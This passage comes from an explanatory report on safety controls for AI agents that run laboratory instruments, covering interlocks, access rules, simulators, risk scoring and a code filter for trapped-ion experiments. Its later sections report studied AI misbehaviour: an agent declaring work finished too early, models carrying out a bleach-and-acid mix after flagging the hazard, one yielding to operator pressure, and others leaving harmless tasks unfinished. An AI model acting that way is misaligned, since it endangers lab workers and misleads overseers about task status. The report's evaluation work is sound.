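so a stage that moves at 2 millimetres per second and slows by 10 millimetres per second every second travels another 0.2 millimetres. Schneider Electric's *Positioning Limits*, part of the manual for an industrial motion controller, describes a rapid stop as soon as an axis crosses a software or hardware limit. On a large beamline stage, 0.2 millimetres is easy to spare. In a TEM, a steeply tilted stage may have only a few micrometres of free travel.

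Limit switches are also less helpful inside a microscope because they mark the ends of the stage's travel, and the stage may hit the lens long before it reaches either end. Some electron microscopes have a touch alarm, which stops the stage when the specimen or its holder makes electrical contact with another part. This can limit the damage, but only after the parts have touched.

Interlocks are the most reliable protection for people. At an X-ray beamline, a shielded enclosure surrounds the experiment. The safety system lets the beam in only when the enclosure is empty and locked, and shuts the beam off if someone opens a door. If an agent sends a command to open the shutter while a door is open, the shutter stays closed. Electron microscopes have similar interlocks on the column vacuum and, in some cases, on detector movements.

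An interlock needs a sensor and a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. For example, a door is open or closed, and a pressure is above or below a threshold. Interlocks are much harder to build for a tip that is about to become blunt or a polymer that has received too many electrons, so they protect people and vacuum systems better than they protect probes and specimens.

Using several protections together can be very effective if they fail for unrelated reasons. If a command check misses one bad command in a hundred and an interlock fails once in a thousand times, only one bad command in 100,000 gets past both. This calculation is wrong if the same mistake can affect both protections. The file with the swapped gas labels would have caused every check that relied on it to be wrong at the same time, but it would not have affected a simple door switch, which doesn't use the file.

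### What EPICS engineers advised

Accelerator engineers were discussing machine-learning software before agents became common in laboratories. In *Safely proceeding machine learning applications*, a 2023 exchange on the EPICS mailing list, Tong Zhang of Michigan State University worried that a model might make risky choices while searching for better settings, and asked whether EPICS's access rules would be enough to prevent harm.

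Joshua Einstein-Curtis replied that a controller should not "even have the ability to output something that might damage anything". He had seen feedback loops go wrong in radio-frequency equipment. He considered access rules useful against configuration errors but did not want them as the main safeguard, because they lie outside the controller. Jemian, an engineer at the Advanced Photon Source, advised building the safeguards first and then operating within them. Henderson, of the company RadiaSoft, wanted to limit a program to the controls it needs. He added that a person should almost always start a process and always oversee it.

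Some laboratories no longer supervise agents constantly, and agents have now tuned lasers and repaired STM tips unattended. The advice about safeguards is less dated because it doesn't depend on how the program chooses its commands. Language models now also work with EPICS directly, and *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) describes one such assistant at a working synchrotron.

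EPICS's *IOC Access Security* describes access rules that can depend on who sends a command, from which computer, to which setting, and on the current state of the machine. In an example for a linear accelerator, engineers may change ordinary settings from the control rooms only while the accelerator is not operating, but operators may change them at any time. Only supervisors and software developers may change the settings of high-voltage supplies, and they must first switch on a separate permission to prevent accidental changes.

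A microscope could use the same kind of rule to block stage movements while a detector is inserted. If the reading a rule depends on is invalid, EPICS ignores the rule, so the rule grants no access. This is safer because a broken sensor then blocks the command.

But the rules are optional, and a controller that starts without a rules file applies none. They also don't apply to programs inside the controller, and they rely on a user name that the sender supplies. According to its documentation, EPICS makes no attempt to stop a "sophisticated saboteur" and leaves that to network and physical security. An agent that runs under an operator's name has all the operator's permissions, so it should have its own user name. The rules also determine who may change a voltage but not how high it may go, so the controller still needs its own limits.

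A beamline engineer can often read and change the limits in an EPICS controller, but it is usually hard to find out which limits the manufacturer's controller enforces on a commercial microscope. Before connecting an agent to the microscope, a laboratory has to ask the manufacturer or assume that its own check is the last one before a command reaches the motor.

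## What can an instrument simulator teach or test?

Discovering a wrong limit on a working microscope can be expensive, so a laboratory that writes its own command checks can test them on a simulator first. A simulator is software that accepts an instrument's commands and returns plausible results without any hardware. In 2021, Kalinin and colleagues imagined simulators that simply replay stored data and others that model both the material and the imaging. They also hoped that public programming contests using simulators would draw in people who have no microscope. *A real-time software simulator for scanning force microscopy* (2013) had already offered a free simulator.

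### Four things to imitate

Simulators differ mainly in what they reproduce, and this determines which mistakes they can reveal.

| What it reproduces | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data, at realistic speed | Software that is too slow or fails on real noise | Any effect that nobody recorded |
| Images of a modelled specimen | Misread images, poor choices of where to look | Damage to the instrument, specimens unlike the model |
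| The physics of the instrument | Wrong focus, magnification or beam current | Faults in parts that the model leaves out |
| The computers and network | Blocked connections, delays, two users in control at once | A harmful command that arrives correctly |

Stored data contain noise from real specimens, so they are a good test of whether an optimiser can handle microscope data. The AFM part of DTMicroscope, an open-source package that also covers STEM, mostly replays stored data. But the data cover only the settings used during recording, so a replay can't show what would happen to the specimen if the software set the voltage ten times as high.

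A programmer who models the specimen knows exactly what the image should contain. In *A Digital Simulation Toolkit*, Zhao, Bhurtel and colleagues (2026) computed clean STM images and added five faults: random electronic noise, slow flicker, stripes from vibration, a curved background, and a drift of up to three pixels from one row to the next. They trained noise-removal programs on pairs of clean and spoiled images. On 200 simulated images of copper, the best program scored 0.98 for similarity to the clean original, where 1 is a perfect match. A program trained on only two images scored 0.58.

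Real images have no clean original to compare against, so experts judged the results by eye and preferred those from the programs trained on simulated images. However, none of the five faults is a change in the tip, so software trained only on these images would have had no examples of the doubled features that a tip with two points produces.

### A copy of the network

*Enabling Autonomous Electron Microscopy for Networked Computation and Steering* (Al-Najjar, Rao and colleagues, 2022) describes a "virtual infrastructure twin" of the STEMs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The microscopes' control computers run Windows on one network, and the Linux server that analyses the data is at another site behind a separate firewall. The twin imitates both networks inside one virtual machine and runs the simulator that comes with Nion Swift, the open-source program that controls the real microscopes.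 Software on the server can check whether a scan is running, record a scan or place the beam at a given point.

Writing and testing this software took several days, during which other people could use the microscope. The software then ran on one of the real STEMs, with an operator present for safety. The server correctly reported whether a scan was running and moved the beam from the centre of the image to a new point. Nothing seems to have gone wrong in the transfer to the microscope, but the demonstration used only two simple functions and did not include a count of errors.

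A copy of the network can help find faults that have little to do with microscopy. For example, a large data transfer can fill a connection and cut the operator off from the microscope, so Al-Najjar and colleagues send data and commands separately. They also built a twin that links four American laboratories. In one test, a user at Brookhaven checked whether the microscope was busy with a scan for a user at another site. The published functions contain no lock, so two users who checked at the same moment could both start a scan. The twin could expose this fault harmlessly if a tester sent both requests at once.

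Accelerator laboratories combine a copy of the control system with a model of the machine. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes software for the ISIS accelerator that adjusts settings and reads values on a simulated machine entirely through a virtual control system. Comparisons with real measurements are not yet available, because ISIS is still replacing the real control system.

### A simulator behind the same checks

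The simulator in NUANCE-MCP is more directly useful for safety because developers can use it to test the command checks. Dos Reis and Dravid placed it behind the same validation code as the live connection, so a request that fails validation in the simulator should also fail at the microscope. Of the 120 tests that need no hardware, 22 cover the validation rules and 32 cover the simulator's results for different kinds of measurement. Because the results are the same on every run, developers can repeat all the tests after each code change and quickly find out if somebody has broken a limit.

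A simulator that shares code with the instrument also shares any mistakes in that code. If the tilt limit is too high for a laboratory's specimen holder, a simulated run won't reveal the error, because the simulator has nothing for the holder to hit. The emulator of Penkov's sputtering machine likewise shared the swapped valve labels.

The simulator covers 20 of the server's 24 function groups. Dos Reis and Dravid describe its output as physically plausible but not "calibrated quantitative ground truth". The output is good enough for testing whether an agent calls the tools in a sensible order, but not for choosing a beam current.

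### Following the beam through the lenses

*A versatile generalized digital twin for Electron Microscopy* (Pfeifer, Lupini and Hoglund, 2026) describes a digital twin of an electron microscope, built at Oak Ridge, that traces the beam from the gun to the detectors. The twin is meant to help users find lens settings for new kinds of experiment, which can otherwise take a lot of trial and error.

The model describes each electron path by its distance *x* from the centre line and its angle θ to that line. Over a gap of length *L*, the angle stays the same and the distance changes to

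*x*₂ = *x*₁ + *L* θ₁.

At a thin lens of focal length *f*, the distance stays the same and the angle changes to

θ₂ = θ₁ − *x*₁ / *f*.

The program applies these steps in order, one lens or gap at a time. It also tracks how much current the apertures block and how far each magnetic lens rotates the image.

The difficulty is that the microscope reports the electrical current in a lens, not its focal length. Varying one lens and watching the beam's width on the camera isn't enough, because the width also depends on the other lenses. Pfeifer and colleagues therefore vary two lenses and look for the current in the first at which changing the second makes no difference to the width. This happens when the first lens focuses the beam to a point exactly at the second. The focal length then follows from

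1/*f* = 1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂,

where *d*₁ is the distance from the beam's previous focus to the first lens and *d*₂ the distance between the two lenses. Each such current gives one equation, and enough of them determine the strengths and positions of all the lenses. The rotation of the image provides a further measurement, which separates a lens's strength from its length.

To test the calibration, Pfeifer and colleagues sent the model's settings to the microscope. They then compared the measured convergence angle (the angle of the cone in which the beam meets the specimen) and camera length (the magnification of a diffraction pattern) with the model's values.

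| Quantity | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence angle (milliradians) | 13.8 | 14.6 | −5% |
| Convergence angle (milliradians) | 4.62 | 4.45 | +4% |
| Camera length (millimetres) | 9.20 | 9.19 | +0.1% |
| Camera length (millimetres) | 29.8 | 31.8 | −6% |
| Camera length (millimetres) | 48.7 | 53.6 | −9% |

The predicted rotation of the pattern was wrong by 1.5 to 4.2 degrees. These are good results for such a simple model, but focus is much more sensitive to error. At the first convergence angle, an error of only 0.4% in one lens current put the focus 246 nanometres away from the specimen, so a person or program still has to refocus. The error grew to 1.5% at a higher lens current, far from the range used for calibration. An optimiser that often explores the edges of its range would therefore tend to choose settings where the twin is least reliable.

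The twin might also help to protect a camera, although its makers don't propose this. The area of a diffraction spot grows with the square of the camera length, so if the real camera length were 9% shorter than predicted, each pixel would receive about 21% more beam than expected. A laboratory could allow for that with a safety margin. But the model assumes that the beam stays centred, and it leaves out the coils that steer the beam sideways, the stage, the valves and the vacuum system.

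### From the simulator to the microscope

The clearest published transfer from a simulator to a real microscope is modest. In *Towards Augmented Microscopy with Reinforcement Learning-Enhanced Workflows*, Xu, Kumar and LeBeau (2022) trained a control policy to centre a STEM's beam on a screen. The policy received 100 points for centring the beam and lost 100 for driving it off the screen or running out of time. It also gained about a point for each step towards the centre and lost about a point for each step away.

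The researchers ran 1,500 training sessions of 20,000 steps each in a simulator to find the best rewards and network settings. At the real microscope's speed of 5.5 steps a second, this would have taken about 63 days of continuous operation. The simulator also exposed bad rewards. When the researchers removed the feedback on individual steps, the policy rarely found the centre. Discovering this on the microscope would have wasted a lot of time, and for a riskier task it might have caused damage.

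With the chosen settings, a policy typically learned the task in the simulator in 3,000 to 4,000 steps, which took three to four minutes. On the microscope it needed 5,000 to 6,000 steps and about 20 minutes, even though the researchers had made the task easier by starting the beam closer to the centre. Most of the extra time came from delays in the lenses and camera.

The policy eventually learned, but it made beginner's mistakes on the real microscope too, including driving the beam off the screen. This did no harm because the beam was weak. A policy that learned stage movement in the same way could hit the lens many times before it improved. For a dangerous task, most of the learning therefore has to happen in the simulator, along with the tuning of the learning method.

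Image-reading software can be trained entirely in a simulator. Much of this work uses Ronchigrams, the patterns that a focused beam makes after passing through a thin, disordered specimen. They show aberrations, the lens faults that blur the beam. *Ronchigram Simulation and Training through Ronchigram.com* (2022) describes a website that teaches people to read them without using costly microscope time. In *Emittance Minimization for Aberration Correction I* (2024), Ma, Zeltmann and colleagues used the site's open-source simulator to make 25,000 patterns for training a neural network. They preferred simulated patterns partly because nobody knows the exact aberrations of a real beam.

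The network estimates the quality of the beam as a single number. On two Thermo Fisher Scientific microscopes, the number rose as expected whenever the researchers made the aberrations worse. It took a few milliseconds to calculate, whereas the usual method takes about two minutes. But the response to one aberration looked odd on one microscope because of a known problem with that installation, and a general simulator can't account for a fault in one machine.

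Ma and colleagues had no true values to compare with, so they do not report whether accuracy dropped between simulation and hardware. *Near-real-time diagnosis of electron optical phase aberrations in scanning transmission electron microscopy* (2022) compared a similar network's output with measurements from the microscope's own correction software. The network got the direction of every aberration right.

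Robotics provides better figures for policies that learn only in simulation. In *SimRetract* (2026), a robot takes over a retractor, a tool that holds tissue aside during surgery, from a surgeon's hand. It grasped the tool in 94% of simulated attempts and 90% of 50 real ones. When the researchers removed the mask that marks the instrument for the software, the success rate fell to 88% in simulation but to 22% on the real robot, so testing only in simulation would have greatly underestimated the mask's importance.

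Performance dropped more between simulation and reality in a task closer in scale to microscopy. *Closed-Loop Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Deformable Microfiber Shape Control* (2026) describes a policy that bends a 50-micrometre-thick silk fibre into a chosen shape. Its error was below 100 micrometres in simulation and averaged 270 micrometres in 24 real trials. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from each of three sources: noisy images, friction and their simplified model of the fibre.

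### Drift, slack, wear and unfamiliar specimens

According to Ma and colleagues, a STEM beam stays well corrected for less than an hour, and the relation between measured aberrations and the lens currents that correct them can shift from day to day. A digital twin calibrated one day may therefore be wrong the next. Comparing the twin's predictions with the microscope's readings during a run, and stopping if they diverge, can help, but only for things that the microscope measures.

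Moving parts also have slack, or backlash. When a motor reverses, it has to take up the slack before the stage moves. With half a micrometre of slack, a command to move back by two micrometres moves the stage by only one and a half. Guinan and colleagues programmed a stage to take images at equal intervals along straight lines, but the real intervals varied considerably. The stage also moved sideways when it should have moved along only one axis. The plan would have passed a test in a simulator that modelled a perfect stage.

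Wear is harder to model. A simulated tip usually stays the same however often it touches the surface, but a real one may change shape at any contact, and nobody can see the change directly. Specimens are also hard to simulate, because researchers often image a specimen to find out what it looks like. Guinan and colleagues warn that training on simulated data can lead to errors if the simulation matches the experiment poorly.

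A common remedy is to vary the simulator at random, so that software can't rely on any one version of it. Xu and colleagues, for example, added random noise to the beam's movements and rotated the directions in which it moved. This helps with variations that somebody has thought of, but it would have helped with the fault that Ma and colleagues found in one of their microscopes only if somebody had known to include that fault.

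### Collisions and damage

Most microscope simulators are built to produce good images or measurements. Even the most ambitious kind that Kalinin and colleagues described in 2021 would simulate the effect of the controls "on images", not on the hardware. If such a simulator receives a command that would drive the stage into the lens, it may return a sharp picture of the new position, so a successful run is not evidence that the command is safe.

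A safety simulator can be much cruder. A little trigonometry is enough to catch a wide specimen that would tilt into the lens. A tip crash on an AFM needs slightly more. If the tip scans at speed *v* up a slope of angle φ, the feedback has to lift it at

*v* tan φ,

so a tip moving at 10 micrometres a second up a 45-degree slope has to rise just as fast. If the feedback can manage only half that speed, the simulator should report a crash. For an electron microscope, it can add up the dose from every image. How much dose the specimen survives is a separate matter, and for a new material somebody usually has to measure it.

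Predicting collisions inside a TEM is harder because the clearances are small. The simulator needs the exact shapes of the lens, the holder and every detector that slides into the column. The manufacturers have these drawings, and the holder may come from a different company than the microscope. A laboratory can measure some of the clearances itself, but bringing the holder close to the lens to measure the gap risks the kind of collision that the simulator is supposed to prevent.

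The manufacturer is therefore the obvious builder. It wouldn't have to publish its drawings, because it could supply a sealed program that takes a proposed position and returns only whether the path is clear. Some scanning electron microscopes already come with a three-dimensional model of the chamber that warns of collisions, so the idea is practical at least in instruments with more room inside. A company might still hesitate, since a customer whose stage hit the lens after the program approved the move would have good reason to ask the company to pay for the damage.

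A laboratory would also have to check the simulator against real accidents, and no published microscope simulator seems to have passed such a test. The cheapest first test would probably use an AFM in open air. A laboratory is unlikely to crash a TEM on purpose, but it could crash a few dozen AFM probes and count how many of the crashes its simulator had predicted.

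## How can the risk of a whole experiment be assessed before it runs?

A simulator can show what a proposed experiment would do, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. In 2021, Kalinin and colleagues hoped for tools that would assess an experiment's risk before it runs. Laboratories already had a method for assessing the risk of experiments that people carry out.

### Likelihood and severity

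An ordinary risk assessment starts with a list of what could go wrong. The Health and Safety Executive's *Risk assessment* (2014), a British guide for employers, recommends looking through old accident records, which often reveal less obvious hazards, and considering occasional jobs such as cleaning and maintenance. Researchers then estimate how likely each failure is and how bad it would be. UC Riverside's *Experimental Risk Assessment Guidance Tool* (2024) counts lost research and damaged property as consequences, alongside injury and death, so the same method can cover a broken microscope. Finally, researchers add controls, such as a limit or a guard, and judge whether they can accept the remaining risk.

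The University of Warwick's *Assessing the Risks* scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Other laboratories use a risk matrix, a coloured grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The University of Illinois cautions that the estimates are always somewhat subjective and depend on a person's experience. Simple scores can also hide large differences.

Suppose an agent records 200 tilt series a year on a transmission electron microscope, each a set of images taken at increasing tilt angles. The specimen may drift out of view, which spoils the series, or the holder may strike the lens. All the figures in this table are invented.

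| | Specimen drifts out of view | Holder strikes the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Cost each time | $200 of microscope time | $200,000 repair |
| Likelihood × severity | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Chance per series, without controls | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average loss per series, without controls | $100 | $200 |
| Chance per series, with controls | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average loss per series, with controls | $20 | $20 |

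Both failures score 5, although one costs a thousand times as much as the other. The average loss is more informative. If failure *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and costs *c*ᵢ, the average loss per series is

L = Σ *p*ᵢ *c*ᵢ.

Without controls, the collision contributes twice as much to this sum as the drift. Adding a tilt limit for the particular holder and software that follows the drifting specimen makes the two contributions equal.

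The two risks have the same average yearly cost, but they would affect the laboratory differently. It can expect about 20 spoiled series a year, worth $4,000 in total, and can plan for them. The collision has only a 2% chance of happening in any one year, but if it did, the laboratory would have to pay the whole $200,000 at once. A laboratory that couldn't pay such a bill should reduce the risk of a collision further.

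The least reliable number in the table is the collision rate of 1 in 10,000 series. To show with 95% confidence that collisions are no more frequent than that, the laboratory would need to run about 30,000 series without one, which would take 150 years. Accident records would help little, because so few exist for machine-learning software. For a rare and expensive failure, it is more practical to examine the planned commands to see whether they would cause it.

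A form that someone fills in once is also less useful with an agent, because the agent may write a new program every few minutes, long after anyone has looked at the form. The assessment then has to be automatic and cover each program.

### A filter between the agent and the ions

The most complete published example seems to be a filter for trapped-ion experiments at Duke University and the University of Maryland. These experiments hold single charged atoms in a vacuum with electric fields and control them with laser pulses. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes its own programs for ARTIQ, a control system that times pulses to the nanosecond. The agent can connect only to the filter, so every program has to go through it.

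Suppose the agent is trying to find the frequency at which a laser excites the ion. It writes a program that steps the laser through a range of frequencies and measures the light from the ion at each one, then submits the program through MCP. The filter first screens the code without running it. It rejects commands that could interfere with the control computer, such as one that starts another program. It also rejects code in which what the hardware does next visibly depends on a measurement.

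If the code passes, the filter runs it in a simulator on a separate computer, with software models in place of the real devices. The simulator lists every hardware operation in order, including each frequency, amplitude, voltage and switching pulse. The filter compares each entry with the laboratory's limits for that device, and a single value out of range blocks the whole program. If only the last of 50 frequencies is too high, the laser receives none of them, whereas a check on single commands would let 49 through and stop the experiment near its end.

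A program that passes receives an authorisation token, a digital permit that works once and only for that exact request. If a program uses a device with no set limits, or if the simulator is unavailable, the filter holds the request until a person decides. The filter's decisions don't involve a language model.

The laboratory is responsible for the limits, including combined limits such as the total power of several channels that drive the same beam. The filter enforces a combined limit only if someone has entered it. It stores approved programs so that it does not simulate identical ones again. An operator who tightens a limit has to cancel the older approvals by hand, which is easy to forget.

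Penkov and colleagues point out that their sputtering system relies on the agent's Recipe key and on interlocks, with no separate permit for each operation. Several rules for a whole run, such as limits on duration and film thickness, existed only in written instructions that the operator applied. The trapped-ion filter is stricter in this respect because every program is examined in full before it runs.

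### What the agent achieved

At Duke, the agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on two ions, a calcium atom and a small molecule containing calcium. It built the routine that prepares them for an experiment. The agent built the routine in five stages, each beginning with a short request and any hardware details it needed. It cooled the ions with a laser, found the frequency that excites the calcium ion, cooled the pair's shared vibration, flipped that ion between two states and measured how long it kept its quantum phase.

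The agent needed no advice in four of the stages. In the third stage, an operator had to tell it to take more data and test its fits more strictly, and later asked for a shorter cooling sequence. The agent then rewrote its method and cut the sequence from about 80 milliseconds to 19. The ions ended up close to the lowest vibration that quantum mechanics allows, with averages of 0.20 and 0.45 quanta left in the two ways they can vibrate along the trap.

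A harder task was to cancel the magnetic noise from the 60-hertz mains supply. This needed a waveform generator that the simulator doesn't cover, so a person had to authorise its use. The correction extended the ion's signal from about 180 microseconds to about 1,480. The agent needed repeated guidance, though. It kept refining an approach that could not improve any further, and several times declared the job finished too early. Wang and colleagues later gave the model most of the same problems separately, and it solved them.

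Every program stayed within the limits, so the filter didn't block this wasted work. The filter protects the hardware but doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense.

The agent had no access to two especially hazardous devices. One is a doser that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The simulator can represent the doser's high-voltage line and gas valve, and the filter refuses any program that operates them. The other is the oven that supplies calcium atoms. The oven has its own power supply outside the ARTIQ system, so the simulator can't represent it, and the laboratory gave the agent no connection to it. A person must approve switching off the field that holds the ions, because all the ions would escape and the laboratory would have to load new ones.

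### How legitimate programs fared

Wang and colleagues submitted 631 realistic calibration programs on the Maryland system, and the filter approved all of them. If these are a fair sample, the true rate of false rejections is probably below 0.5%. Under deliberate attack in the same series of tests, the filter enforced its configured limits but left some gaps, which the researchers plan to close.

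The result is very good for routine calibration. These programs cover the same kinds of procedure the agent had run at Duke, in which every operation is known before the first measurement. The filter is designed to reject programs that react to measurements as they run, so a laboratory that uses such programs would see many more rejections.

The Maryland tests also used the live control hardware without any trapped ions. They show that the filter works with a second laboratory's equipment, but not that the agent could calibrate that laboratory's experiment. Moving the filter to a microscope would take more work because someone would first have to build a simulator that lists every operation as thoroughly as the ARTIQ simulator does.

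### One path out of a million

The filter excludes these programs because a simulator has to supply a result for every measurement, and this one always supplies the same result. If the real measurement differs, the program may take a branch that the simulator never followed.

Suppose a program makes 20 yes-or-no measurements and chooses between two next steps after each. The number of possible paths is

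2²⁰ = 1,048,576,

and the dry run follows one of them. At one second per path, simulating them all would take about 12 days. With 30 measurements it would take 34 years. If the program instead repeats a step until a measurement gives the right answer, the number of paths has no fixed limit.

Loops of this last kind are common in microscopy. For example, an STM approaches a surface by taking a step, measuring, and repeating until it detects a current. If the simulator always returns zero current, the tip never arrives, and if it always returns a high current, the tip stops after the first step, so neither run resembles a real approach. A simulator with a model of the surface would be more realistic, but only for surfaces like the modelled one.

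The agent at Duke could still react to its results between programs. It ran a fixed program, read the data and wrote the next program, which also went through the filter. This works for most calibration, but not when the reaction has to come within microseconds. Wang and colleagues leave programs that react that quickly to future work.

Following every path isn't always necessary, though. A program that records one of two possible images after each of 20 measurements contains only 40 image commands, and software can check all 40 without working out which ones will run. A limit on the total dose is also manageable. If the two images at step *i* would deliver doses *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, the total dose *D* can't exceed the sum of the larger ones,

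*D* ≤ Σ max(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ).

This shortcut fails when the safety of one step depends on earlier ones. A ten-micrometre stage move may be harmless from one position and cause a collision from another, so the software has to account for which branches the program took. A position limit in the stage's own controller helps because it applies to the actual move, whichever branches led to it.

### Volumes, collisions and chemicals

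Google's VERID system assesses experiments for a liquid-handling robot. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a digital twin of the robot and everything on its work surface. It tracks the contents of every container, the remaining pipette tips, and which plates have lids on. Before the robot carries out a stage of an experiment, VERID copies this record and runs the stage on the copy, skipping through any waiting periods. It repeats the check when the agent submits the stage to the hardware, in case something has changed.

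Starting the assessment from the current state helps catch problems left by earlier experiments. For example, an otherwise safe command to draw 200 microlitres from a well will suck in air if an earlier experiment emptied it. The trapped-ion filter, by contrast, assesses each program only by its own operations.

In one experiment, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. VERID blocked the move because eight tips need at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. A person could easily have missed the 0.8-millimetre difference. The agent immediately changed its plan and mixed the liquid with seven tips, which need only 63.0 millimetres.

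The new plan avoided the collision but caused an error in the data. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips, and the film later washed into the samples and added about 41% more dye. The eighth tip, which had stayed dry, gave the right amount and therefore looked faulty. The agent found the cause by repeating the mixing with a different tip left dry, and the apparent fault moved to that tip. VERID's virtual run could not have predicted the error, because it calculates volumes and positions but not how liquid clings to plastic.

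VERID also has rules against combining chemicals that react dangerously. All three published case studies used only food dye and water, so they don't show how well these rules work. Delley and colleagues don't report how many plans the virtual run rejected in total, or how many of the rejections were mistaken.

Software also needs the chemical rules in a form it can apply, but most laboratories have them only as ordinary sentences. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to translate them. Given a warning against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, the model should produce the names of the two substances, the actions the rule covers (pouring, transferring and mixing), a condition on what the receiving container already holds, and an instruction to block the action.

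For rules from sources that the model had not seen in training, its translations reproduced the exact condition only 23% of the time, although other wordings may also have worked. In a simulated laboratory with these checks in place, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8%, compared with 39.5% when the same model translated the rules before training. This is a substantial improvement, but a chemist would still need to correct the translations before a laboratory could rely on them.

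### Can a model judge the hazards itself?

One argument for letting a language model do the whole assessment is that it has been trained on a great deal of text about laboratory accidents and might recognise a danger that no rule mentions.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 164 laboratory tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. One part of the test used multiple-choice questions. In the other, open-ended part, the models had to identify and explain the hazards and plan a safe course of action, which in the most dangerous cases meant refusing the task. Scores were on average 32 points lower in the open-ended part.

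| | Multiple choice | Open safety tasks | Serious hazards underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the best overall score on the open tasks, yet it underestimated about a third of the serious hazards. Part of the difficulty was that the models focused little on transparent glassware in images. They also did much worse when the researchers removed the written safety standards from their instructions, so a laboratory that uses a model to assess risk should at least include those standards.

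Newer models have overtaken these, and a more recent test suggests that recognising hazards is no longer the main problem. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models eleven tasks in which the request sounds harmless but something in the scene makes it dangerous. For example, an operator asks for a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which produce chlorine gas when mixed. Six of the tasks take place in a laboratory, and four of those come from LabSafety Bench, an earlier test of whether models recognise laboratory hazards in text and pictures.

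Alt presented each task in several ways, from a question in a chat to full control of a simulated robot arm. Across all six models, the share of attempts that ended in the dangerous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm. The whole increase came from the three models with open weights.

| Model | Dangerous actions, from chat to robot arm | Harmless tasks left unfinished in continuous control |
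|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% to 80% | 9–12% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% to 80% | 9–12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% to 90% | 9–12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Between 11% and 31%, no trend | 9–12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% or less throughout | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less throughout | 28% |

In 73% of the dangerous attempts, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted. Before pouring the bleach into the acid, DeepSeek's model called the chlorine "a genuine hazard worth flagging". It poured anyway and planned to mention the gas in its report. This model might have written a correct safety assessment beforehand and still carried out the dangerous step.

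Claude Fable 5.2 nearly always declined at first but often gave in when the operator insisted, even though the operator added no information about the hazard. The two GPT models never gave in, but they left many harmless tasks unfinished, often because they stopped to ask where to pour a liquid. Some tasks went unfinished because the arm in the simulator couldn't always reach what it needed.

Alt ran the models at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one. Even so, a good score on written hazard questions is poor evidence of how a model will behave when it controls equipment. Alt suggests a separate monitor that checks each action against the laboratory's records, which is close to what VERID does.

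Models may also overlook hazards that arise from a combination of readings. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) describes a test of five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 scenarios. They were almost perfect when one sensor exceeded its limit. When several sensors were high but each was still below its limit, none of the models gave a warning. For dangers that add up, such as several vapours with the same effect on the body, ordinary code can do this easily. It divides each reading *x*ᵢ by its limit *l*ᵢ and raises an alarm if

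Σ *x*ᵢ / *l*ᵢ > 1.

Three vapours, each at 40% of its limit, give a total of 1.2 and trigger the alarm. Somebody still has to know that the vapours' effects add up, and a model might help by suggesting which readings to add together.

Wang and colleagues propose a similar division of work for their filter, with a language model flagging dangers that the numerical limits can't describe. If the model could object to experiments but never approve them, the laboratory would be no less protected when it missed a hazard than it would be without the model. But it would raise false alarms. If it hesitated as often as GPT-6 Astra did in Alt's test, it could interrupt someone for about one harmless task in four.

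## How can software explore when the safe range is not known in advance?

The filter at Duke could block a bad program because someone had worked out a limit for each device beforehand. Agents in other physics laboratories often rely on preset limits too. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), the user and the agent agree on a range for every setting before the experiment starts, based on what the hardware can sustain rather than its absolute maximum.

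A fixed range works badly when the safe setting depends on the specimen or the day. For example, an AFM scan speed that is harmless on a flat film may blunt the tip on a rough one. Wang, Ruppert and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Scan for Atomic Force Microscopy Based on Online Optimisation*, note that operators usually choose a safe, low speed, which is slower than necessary on specimens that vary a lot. Their software adjusts the speed during the scan to balance speed against accuracy.

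Software that looks for the limits of the safe range by trial and error may cause damage during a trial. Two methods from control engineering reduce this risk. Safe Bayesian optimisation restricts which settings the software may try, and control barrier functions restrict how fast it may approach unsafe conditions.

### Trying only settings that are probably safe

Safe Bayesian optimisation adds a second model to the ordinary method's model of the results. The second model estimates a safety quantity, such as the force on the specimen, again with an expected value μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*) for each setting *x*. The software may try a setting only if

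μ(*x*) + βσ(*x*) < limit,

where β determines how cautious the software is.

Suppose a specimen tolerates a force of 10 nanonewtons and β is 2. If the model predicts 7 ± 1 nanonewtons, the upper bound is 9 and the software may go ahead. If it predicts 8 ± 1.5, the bound is 11 and the software blocks the trial, even though the expected force is below the limit. When the model is correct and its errors follow a bell curve, the true force exceeds the bound in about 2.3% of cases, or about 0.14% with β = 3. With β = 2, a hundred trials whose upper bound equals the limit would therefore include about two breaches.

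Somebody still has to know that this specimen tolerates 10 nanonewtons. The software only learns which settings keep the force below that.

The software starts at a setting known to be safe. In a hypothetical example, a scan at 2 micrometres per second has produced a force of 4 nanonewtons. The software then tries 3 micrometres per second and measures 5 nanonewtons.

| Scan speed (micrometres per second) | Predicted force before the second scan | Upper bound | Predicted force after it | Upper bound |
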